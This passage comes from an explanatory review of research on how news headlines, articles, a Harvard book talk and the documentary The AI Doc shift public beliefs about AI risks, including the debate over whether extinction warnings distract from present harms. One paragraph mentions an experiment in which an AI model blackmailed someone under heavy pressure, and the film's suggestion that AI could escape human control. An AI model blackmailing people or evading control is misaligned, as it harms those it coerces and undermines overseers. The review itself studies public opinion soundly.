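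However, calling a chatbot precise and objective gives readers a reason to trust it, while replacing "answers" with "outputs an answer" gives them almost no new information. Silva Luna and colleagues also measured how much people trusted the chatbot, how credible and useful they found it, and whether they intended to use it. None of these is a belief about how AI could cause harm, so the findings of both experiments can be correct.

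FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a communications guide, advises writers to distinguish AI explicitly from human thinking. According to the institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), the research behind its strategies included interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 US adults. Telling readers that AI does not think as people do adds information, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the wording and kept the facts the same. Their result gives writers little reason to expect that avoiding words like "thinks" will calm or alarm readers, but it is not evidence against explaining the difference explicitly.

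The German article experiment also provides only limited evidence for an effect of benefit-versus-risk framing. Progress articles produced 0.43 points more trust than risk articles when the chatbot had no description, but the gap almost disappeared with either description. In a second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages, framed as progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The framing had no direct effect on what they thought of the chatbot. Progress articles reduced fear, which in turn raised trust by about 0.05 points, too little to matter much to any one reader.

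### When the question matches the harm in the text

The clearest evidence that a text can change a specific belief comes from research on environmental damage, a risk that does not dominate debate about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and groups that read one paragraph. The negative paragraph was about AI's electricity use and included the example that putting AI into every Google search would use as much power as Ireland does in a year. The positive paragraph was about AI cutting energy use in buildings. Participants then rated AI's impact on four things, from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

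| AI's impact on | Control group average | Change after negative paragraph | Change after positive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Humanity | 32.8 | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| The participant's own work | 31.4 | −5.7 | −2.3 |
| The participant's own life | 36.8 | −5.7 | +3.3 |

After people read the negative paragraph, their beliefs about AI's effect on the environment changed nearly three times as much as their views of its effect on humanity and five times as much as their expectations about work. The changes for work and life were also no longer statistically significant when Brodeur and colleagues left out controls for factors such as age and earlier AI use. Readers seem to have come to believe in a specific threat, which also made their general view of AI somewhat more negative. If the paragraph had only put them in a bad mood about AI, all four answers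 should have fallen by similar amounts.

A demand effect probably doesn't explain the whole change. When the researchers asked what the negative paragraph implied about AI's environmental impact, the average answer was below −70. Readers' own view was only about −21, so they did not simply repeat the text. People can also evidently change their view of a threat while becoming less sure that they understand it. The negative paragraph left readers feeling less informed about AI and the environment, by about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the positive paragraph had a similar effect.

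Spillover may depend on how broadly a text describes AI. The positive paragraph, which did not significantly change expectations for humanity, was about technology in buildings. The negative one was about ChatGPT, internet searches and AI servers worldwide, so readers had more reason to apply it to AI as a whole. It also lowered people's planned use of AI chatbots in the coming months by 9.3 points.

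Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave about 1,150 people in Germany one of six short news articles about robots that share factory workers' tasks. Each article gave a positive or negative account of how the robots affect job security, accidents or workers' autonomy. Readers noticed the tone, and their ratings of how positive the articles were differed by 69% between the positive and negative versions. But their ratings of the robots' overall value barely differed, at 60.0% after positive articles and 56.8% after negative ones.

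The topic of the article had no significant overall effect, but the study may have missed effects on specific concerns because everyone answered the same general questions about the robots' risks, benefits and value. Workers who read about job cuts, for example, answered no separate question about them. Tone affected perceived risk more for some topics than for others, so readers probably noticed more than whether the news was good or bad.

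### Comparing the effects

The scales differ, but dividing each change by the full width of its scale allows a rough comparison. In the table, a general outcome is an overall judgement of a technology, and a specific one concerns a particular harm or safeguard.

| Text | Comparison | Outcome | Type | Change as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, US, 2020 | Danger vs progress | Support for AI | General | 5% |
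| Article on risks, US, 2024 | Article vs definition only | Average of five expected effects | General | 13% |
| Article on risks, US, 2024 | Article vs definition only | Support for developing AI | General | 11% |
| Paragraph on electricity, US, 2025 | Paragraph vs no text | Effect on the environment | Specific | 15% |
| Paragraph on electricity, US, 2025 | Paragraph vs no text | Effect on humanity | General | 5% |
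| Doomsday packet, US, 2026 | After vs before | Effect on society | General | 10% |
| Doomsday packet, US, 2026 | After vs before | Confidence in safety testing | Specific | 8% |
| Chatbot article, Germany, 2025 | Risk vs progress, no description | Trust in the chatbot | General | 7% |
| Robot article, Germany | Negative vs positive | Overall value of the robots | General | 3% |

Comparing a negative text with a positive one adds their two effects together, so the 3% for robots is even smaller relative to the 13% for the risk article than it looks. One paragraph on electricity changed its target belief by a larger share of the scale than eight pages of warnings changed anything, so length does not explain the differences. A better explanation may be that the question closely matched the text and few people had a firm opinion to begin with. The control group's average on the environment was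 close to the middle of the scale.

Judging by the standard errors that Brodeur and colleagues report, the belief about the environment changed by about half a standard deviation of the answers, and the belief about humanity by about a sixth. The gap between the two sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested was also about a sixth of a standard deviation. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines changed the specific threat belief they targeted by about 6% of its scale, less than the paragraph on electricity did.

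All these researchers measured opinion in the same session as the reading, so none of them could observe adoption. A general dislike of AI and a specific belief might also fade at different speeds. A reader may forget the comparison with Ireland but still feel uneasy about AI, or the reverse.

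## Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries

According to the distraction hypothesis, held by many critics of warnings about extinction from AI, such warnings draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. The warnings might instead make people worry more about harms such as deepfakes and job loss, because people who read warnings about AI often come away thinking worse of AI in general. Researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis in experiments, but it covers public opinion, news coverage and government policy, and an experiment with headlines can test only part of that.

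### The argument and its advocates

The argument has three steps:

1. People and institutions can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of that attention.
3. Present harms therefore get less concern, money and regulation than they otherwise would.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that treating extinction as a global priority would divert attention from biased decisions and from AI's effects on workers, privacy and cybersecurity. They were responding to a Center for AI Safety statement, signed by leading researchers and company heads, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They reasoned that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't study every risk at once, and that public debate can settle on one topic because people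 take cues from each other about what deserves attention. They thought research on extinction should continue, but at a lower priority.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the journal's editors comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft among the existing dangers, and accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary ones.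 As an example, they cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they called toothless.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, from Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, and from Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta. Clegg's agreement is awkward for those who think that extinction talk serves the industry, because he was speaking for one of its largest companies. The ethicists featured in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blamed journalists, saying that reporters who invite predictions of disaster do the public a disservice.

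Critics were still making this argument in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender and others told the BBC that month that AI companies' warnings distract from the harm the companies are doing.

Some of these critics accuse companies of distracting the public on purpose, while others say only that attention drifts. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies have such a strategy. They point out that tobacco and energy firms usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens legislators may end up with more regulation. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on extinction risk. A company's motive doesn't settle whether the public is distracted, because a deliberate attempt might fail and sincere warnings might still crowd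 out other concerns.

Calling something a distraction also implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Price replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on the risk from a species-threatening technology, he suggests about one in ten million, his figure for the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Someone who accepts that rule might think some displacement of other worries worthwhile. Survey evidence can show whether displacement happens, but not whether it would be bad.

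### Three experiments with extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi's three headline experiments are the most direct test. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

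Participants read five headlines about either existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, each with a short opening text, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then answered up to three kinds of question about each category of outcome: how capable AI is of causing it, how likely it is within the next ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the answers of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

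| Question | Study | Scale | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
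| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe that it could also cause immediate harm. Displacement would make the figures for immediate risks negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is still significant after the correction. On the five-point capability scale, ratings of immediate risks rose by roughly half to two-thirds as much as ratings of existential risks.

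The size of the fall that the data leave open matters too. For the impact of immediate risks in Study 3, the estimate was 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, which is enough to work out an approximate 95% interval:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

A fall of more than about 0.18 points, or about 2% of the width of the 1-to-10 scale, is therefore hard to reconcile with Study 3. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to 0.39 for capability.

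These limits are narrow enough to rule out a one-for-one exchange of worries. On the ten-point capability scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of existential risks by 0.31. A one-for-one exchange would have lowered ratings of immediate risks by the same amount, but the interval extends down only to −0.11. It also excludes an exchange at half that rate, which would have lowered them by about 0.16. Ratings of immediate risks may still have fallen slightly, perhaps by one point for every three or four gained on existential risks.

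### The fall in Study 2

Study 2 fits Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion less well. In it, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but a result just above that threshold is nearly as strong as one just below it. The fall was nearly 5% of its scale's width, not much smaller than the 6% or 7% rise, on a five-point scale, in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm.

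Such a fall might plausibly occur because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction, even if that person is as sure as before that the software is biased. In the same study, the perceived likelihood of immediate risks rose by 0.36 points, though that result was not significant after the correction. If someone had started at 7 on both questions, likelihood would have risen to 7.36 and impact would have fallen to 6.58, so their product would have barely changed, from 49 to 48.4. Ratings aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a person might see present harms as less grave without seeing them as a smaller problem overall.

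The fall did not recur in Study 3. The gap between the two studies, about half a point, is larger than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, whereas everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement from each category, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, or the result of Study 2 might have been a fluke.

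Averaging the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.16 points. Because the p-value in Study 2 was below 0.005, its standard error was at most about 0.15, so the 95% interval for the average is, at its widest, about −0.36 to 0.05. The studies are therefore consistent with a modest loss of perceived impact, up to about 4% of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi's title says that existential narratives "do not distract". In the article, they conclude more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a better description of the results.

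### What the headlines could not test

Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate risks higher for capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally for impact. None of these ratings measured worry. The equal impact ratings are odd, because human extinction should be hard to match. Participants may have let their doubts about whether extinction would happen affect how they rated its impact.

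The control group creates a different problem. Its members read nothing, so the experiment compared extinction headlines with no headlines. It did not test what happens when an extinction story replaces one about immediate harms such as deepfakes, as can happen in a newspaper with limited space. If stories about immediate harms make readers more worried about those harms, then replacing them with extinction stories leaves readers less worried about those harms than they would have been, even if no reader's worry ever falls. Measuring that difference would mean comparing people who read the existential headlines with people who read about immediate harms, and asking both groups about immediate harms.

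In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her wording leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

### Worry during the pandemic

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists were debating whether one worry displaces another. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Researchers developed the hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and some found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession.

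The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of whether one worry displaces another than any set of headlines could be. People in Britain talked about climate change much less during the pandemic but considered it about as serious as before. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% after it began.

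Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, that as worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, only partly because people saw them as related. If AI works the same way, the first step of the distraction argument is right that fear of extinction draws attention away from other AI risks, but probably wrong that it reduces worry about them.

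The comparison with climate change has limits. Climate protests, wildfires in Australia and a new net-zero law also fell between Evensen and colleagues' two surveys, and could have offset any fall in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, because opinions tend to become more stable as a topic becomes familiar. Many people have only recently begun to think about AI, so their worries about it may be easier to displace, more like concern about climate change in 2008 than in 2020.

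### Rankings can change when ratings do not

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks by impact in Study 1. They added a ranking by likelihood in Study 2, then dropped both rankings from Study 3. Their article gives no ranking results in its main text, so its statement that immediate harms remain people's "top priorities" rests on average ratings.

Average ratings are a poor guide to how many people changed their ranking of the risks. Suppose that 100 people all rate present harms at 8 out of 10. Ten of them rate extinction at 7 and the others rate it at 5. After reading some headlines, the ten raise extinction to 10 and nobody else changes an answer. The average rating of extinction rises by 0.3, about as much as the rise on the ten-point capability scale in Study 3, and present harms stay at 8, but a tenth of the group now ranks extinction first. If all 100 had instead raised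 extinction by 0.3 points, the average would have risen by the same amount without changing anyone's ranking.

Research on agenda-setting suggests that issues do compete when people rank them. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) attributes this to limits on news time and public attention. A network newscast had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and people named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when interviewers let them name as many as they liked. Zhu compared 48 weeks of news from June 1990 with polls on the most important problem facing the United States. News about either the federal budget deficit or the Persian Gulf conflict drew people away from the other as their top concern.

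Recession did not fit the pattern. News about the deficit or the conflict increased the share of people who named recession the most important problem, perhaps because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Similarly, a story about superintelligence that also mentions mass unemployment may draw more attention to job loss than it takes away. Zhu analysed national totals rather than individuals, so the results can't show which people changed their minds.

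Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They found that issues mostly compete for the public's attention, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that period. These polls somewhat exaggerate competition, because most respondents give only a few answers. They also compare AI with every other national problem, and AI usually ranks low on such lists (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In these polls, worries about extinction, fraud and jobs could together move AI up the list, mainly by drawing attention away from issues such as crime or housing. Those worries would compete with each other when a pollster asks which AI threat matters most.

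### Laws, funding and officials' time

Most advocates of the distraction hypothesis care less about survey answers than about what governments do. A legislature can pass only so many bills, and a pound spent on one research grant can't go to another. Ratings of concern are almost useless for detecting this kind of displacement, because voters might remain just as worried about biased algorithms while every official who used to work on that problem moves to a new team on loss of control.

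Even so, present harms don't necessarily lose out when total time is fixed, because extinction may take time from subjects unrelated to AI. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings a year on AI, all on present harms, and extinction then takes up 30% of the AI hearings. If there are still ten, present harms get seven. But if alarm about extinction persuades the legislature to hold 15, present harms get more than ten. The break-even point is 10 / 0.7, or slightly over 14 hearings. The extra hearings would take time from other subjects, and Richards and colleagues did worry about climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as well as other AI risks.

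They also described a conflict that more time wouldn't resolve. A government might restrict the open release of models and training data to prevent an AI from escaping human control, but this could also make AI systems less transparent and help a few large companies continue to dominate the market. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such trade-offs exist. For example, someone focused on present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone focused on extinction might consider that ineffective.

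Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that governments had neglected present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 did focus on existential risks, but Swoboda and colleagues thought this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than local air pollution. They also cited evidence that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations working on present harms kept receiving funding.

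These examples count against the strongest claims, such as that extinction talk had taken over AI policy, but they can't show what would have happened without that talk. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT probably explains both. ChatGPT could equally explain why interest in AI ethics grew, and that interest might have grown faster or more slowly if nobody had mentioned extinction.

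According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, policymakers moved away from the subject of extinction at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, after giving it a large place at the conferences of the previous two years. Brookings welcomed the change, arguing that resources were limited and other risks more urgent. If the third step of the argument is right, present harms should regain money and time as talk of extinction declines. If officials instead lost interest in AI risks of every kind, the two sorts of worry would seem to reinforce each other more than they compete.

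*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review from September 2026, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that extinction narratives don't distract individuals from other risks, but leaves open whether those narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

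### Whether worries about AI reinforce each other

People who reject the distraction hypothesis often also argue that worries about AI are complements, meaning that more of one leads to more of another. Part of their case concerns policy. A regulator with the power to inspect AI models could check for bias and dangerous capabilities in the same inspection. Price argues that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that addressing them together would waste less of the limited money and time available. Early decisions about a technology can also restrict later ones, so rules made for today's AI systems may determine how much control people have over future systems.

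Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they fear that such an emotive subject might backfire. They also expect research on detecting manipulation by AI systems to be useful right away, whatever happens in the long run. But they dispute that anyone needs the threat of extinction to justify that research.

The psychological part of the case has some support. In Study 1, extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing both immediate and existential harm, and the surveys described earlier found that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. But these higher ratings may only reflect a lower opinion of AI in general. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, which examines which answers tend to go together, showed that participants treated existential and immediate risks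 as distinct, so their answers reflected more than one general attitude, although a worse mood can still strengthen distinct beliefs at the same time.

No one seems to have directly replicated the three experiments. The closest test is the "Doomsday" packet used by Hou and colleagues, whose few readers did not come to expect less job loss. Nor has anyone shown that news about present harms affects concern about extinction in the same way. News about chatbots harming teenagers might leave that concern unchanged, increase it, or make extinction seem like science fiction by comparison.

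Hoes and Gilardi collected their last data in June 2024. The "AI 2027" scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the following year, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes them as part of a dramatic resurgence of existential-risk claims. Warnings became more prominent still in September 2026. If the experiment were repeated now, many people in the control group would already have seen extinction headlines, so showing the treatment group five more might make little difference. The two groups could then give nearly identical answers even if two years of coverage had changed what both worried about.

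## What documentaries, films and public talks change

A film or public talk can hold people's attention for an hour or more, long enough to set out a whole argument and answer some objections, so it might change beliefs more than a few headlines do. Any change is also harder to measure, because audiences choose to come, know what the speaker thinks and have often read about the event beforehand.

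### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

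Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 people.

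The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can jump a whole range when a few people cross the 60% line, so the mean is a better measure of how far the audience moved. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

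| Had heard or read about AI extinction risk | People | Moved up | Same range | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing before and raised their estimate. The experts' estimates probably stayed the same because they had already heard the arguments and made up their minds about them. Starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain it, since all these groups started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the counterarguments may have meant more to experts, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

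The researchers asked the familiarity question only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening might look back and decide that they had known very little, and that alone could produce part of the pattern in the table. Asking the question as people arrived would have avoided this problem.

Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. It compares two explanations of why 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers moved up. In one, the chance of moving up is exactly the observed 29 in 35, and in the other it is one half:

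(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The first explanation fits so well partly because the researchers took its value from the data, which gave the highest possible ratio. Even so, the result makes random variation a poor explanation for the rise. But it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or just being polite, since either would produce a rise.

### What else could explain the rise

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. Its average estimate was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, though they were not asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. About 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll.

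Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but it limits what we can infer about everyone else. The general public includes many more newcomers, who were the most persuadable people at the Harvard talk. However, the 15 near-newcomers there had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and newcomers who would never do that may be harder to persuade.

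Dropout probably explains some of the rise, but not all of it. Forty people completed only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 people would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise completely, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average, which is more than the near-newcomers raised theirs.

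Demand effects are harder to rule out, since everyone had just heard Soares argue his case. The anonymity of the responses helps, but some people may still have wanted to give the answer that seemed expected.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as evidence of genuine persuasion, but a person who wanted to agree with the speaker could have raised both their estimate and their confidence rating. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise and reached 96%, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

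Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of its effect, and Kestin ran the conversation. They published enough detail for others to check their calculations, and they acknowledge most of these weaknesses themselves. But their abstract reports the medians and not the means, which makes the rise look three times as large. A repeat by researchers with no stake in the book would be more convincing, especially if it included people at a talk on another subject and questioned everyone again weeks later. The study shows that an hour of argument raised perceived likelihood that evening, but this does not yet amount to adoption.

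### Why counting only people who moved up misleads

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Each group read one news article or watched one video about human extinction from AI, and answered the same questions before and after.

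The group reported that awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. Before and after each item, participants ranked the events they thought might cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted the item as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher the second time or named it only then. They counted everyone else as showing no effect, including people who ranked AI lower.

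This rule can't give a result below zero. Suppose a video changes nobody's mind, but people answer a little carelessly, so 20% rank AI higher the second time and 20% rank it lower. The average is unchanged, yet under this rule the video would count as having raised awareness in 20% of its viewers.

In a less formal survey, people's estimates of AI risk moved in both directions. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans read one of several short arguments and estimated, before and after, the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. After reading, 20% gave a higher estimate, 15% gave a lower one and 65% gave the same one, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the people who raised their estimates would make the effect look larger than it was.

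Some of the changes in people's answers were noise. People changed their answers more often in both directions when they used a slider, since it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some participants read a sham argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and their answers were similar to everyone else's.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. This time, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's rule, about 18% of participants would count as more aware, even though estimates clearly fell overall.

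The Observatory's other main result avoids this flaw because it is an average, so anyone who lowered their estimate pulled it down. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A reader of the study's summary suggested relying on such average changes, and one of the researchers replied that the full paper used them too. But the study had no control group, and people who name AI right after watching a video about it may just be remembering the video.

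In a follow-up in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Awareness, counted the same way, rose in about 30% of the people who saw items from Fox News and 52% of those who read an article in *The Economist*. With only 50 people per item, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. Three other items scored 48%, a difference of two people from *The Economist* article.

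This time the researchers also asked about concern, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Before they saw anything, 12.3% of participants in the April 2023 follow-up named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in December 2022. The Observatory suggested that news about ChatGPT was responsible. That is plausible, although the first round included Dutch people and the second did not. If the Observatory is right, months of ordinary news had already introduced some people to the threat, and later films and articles would reach fewer people who were new to it.

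### *The AI Doc*

In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in US cinemas on 27 March 2026, the director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and wants to know whether this is a good time to have a child. Roher, who made the film with Charlie Tyrell, asks many of the interviewees this question. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, people who expect it to bring a golden age, and critics more worried about the harm it does now.

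*"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the film draws on more than 40 interviews and covers extinction as well as suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, job loss and the environmental impact of data centres. The film ends with a call to action by Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and a code viewers can scan to reach a campaign website.

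On Rotten Tomatoes, 90% of 48 reviews of *The AI Doc* were positive, and the site summarized the film as "a balanced inquiry". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, welcomed it as part of a conversation about AI that everyone should have more often. Silverstein thought that the film never pretended to be neutral, and that the directors let their interviewees contradict one another without judging who was right.

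The harshest criticism of the film's balance came from the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. She argued that the film presented people who predict extinction as ordinary experts and left out their more extreme proposals. She also objected that Harris appears as a moderate, although his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk.

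One of Weiss-Blatt's objections is to an interviewee's claim, made to Roher, that an AI model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replied that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. Viewers who did not know this may have left more convinced than the experiment justified that AI could escape human control.

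Other critics thought the film was unbalanced in a different way. After a screening on 28 May, a panel of academics agreed that it included diverse voices but amplified hype and anxiety, which help AI companies attract investment, and gave too little attention to present harms. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026), one panellist asked why it had not addressed growing inequality. In Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the reviewer wanted to hear more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who appears only briefly.

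These judgements are about the film's content. Weiss-Blatt's fear that the film spreads panic and the Dartmouth panel's fear that it draws attention from present harms are predictions about audiences, and no one seems to have published a study of the film's viewers. Counting each side's minutes on screen would not show how the film affects them. In the AI Impacts survey, a few counterarguments were apparently enough to turn a small rise into a fall, so a film with many frightening interviews and some hopeful ones might move viewers either way.

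Weiss-Blatt notes that Harris hoped the film would be something like *An Inconvenient Truth* for AI. Researchers studied the audience of *An Inconvenient Truth*, and they had studied an earlier film about the end of the world in even more detail.

### Nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the US network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Opponents of the arms race organised viewing parties, conservatives called it propaganda, and psychiatrists warned that it might traumatise people.

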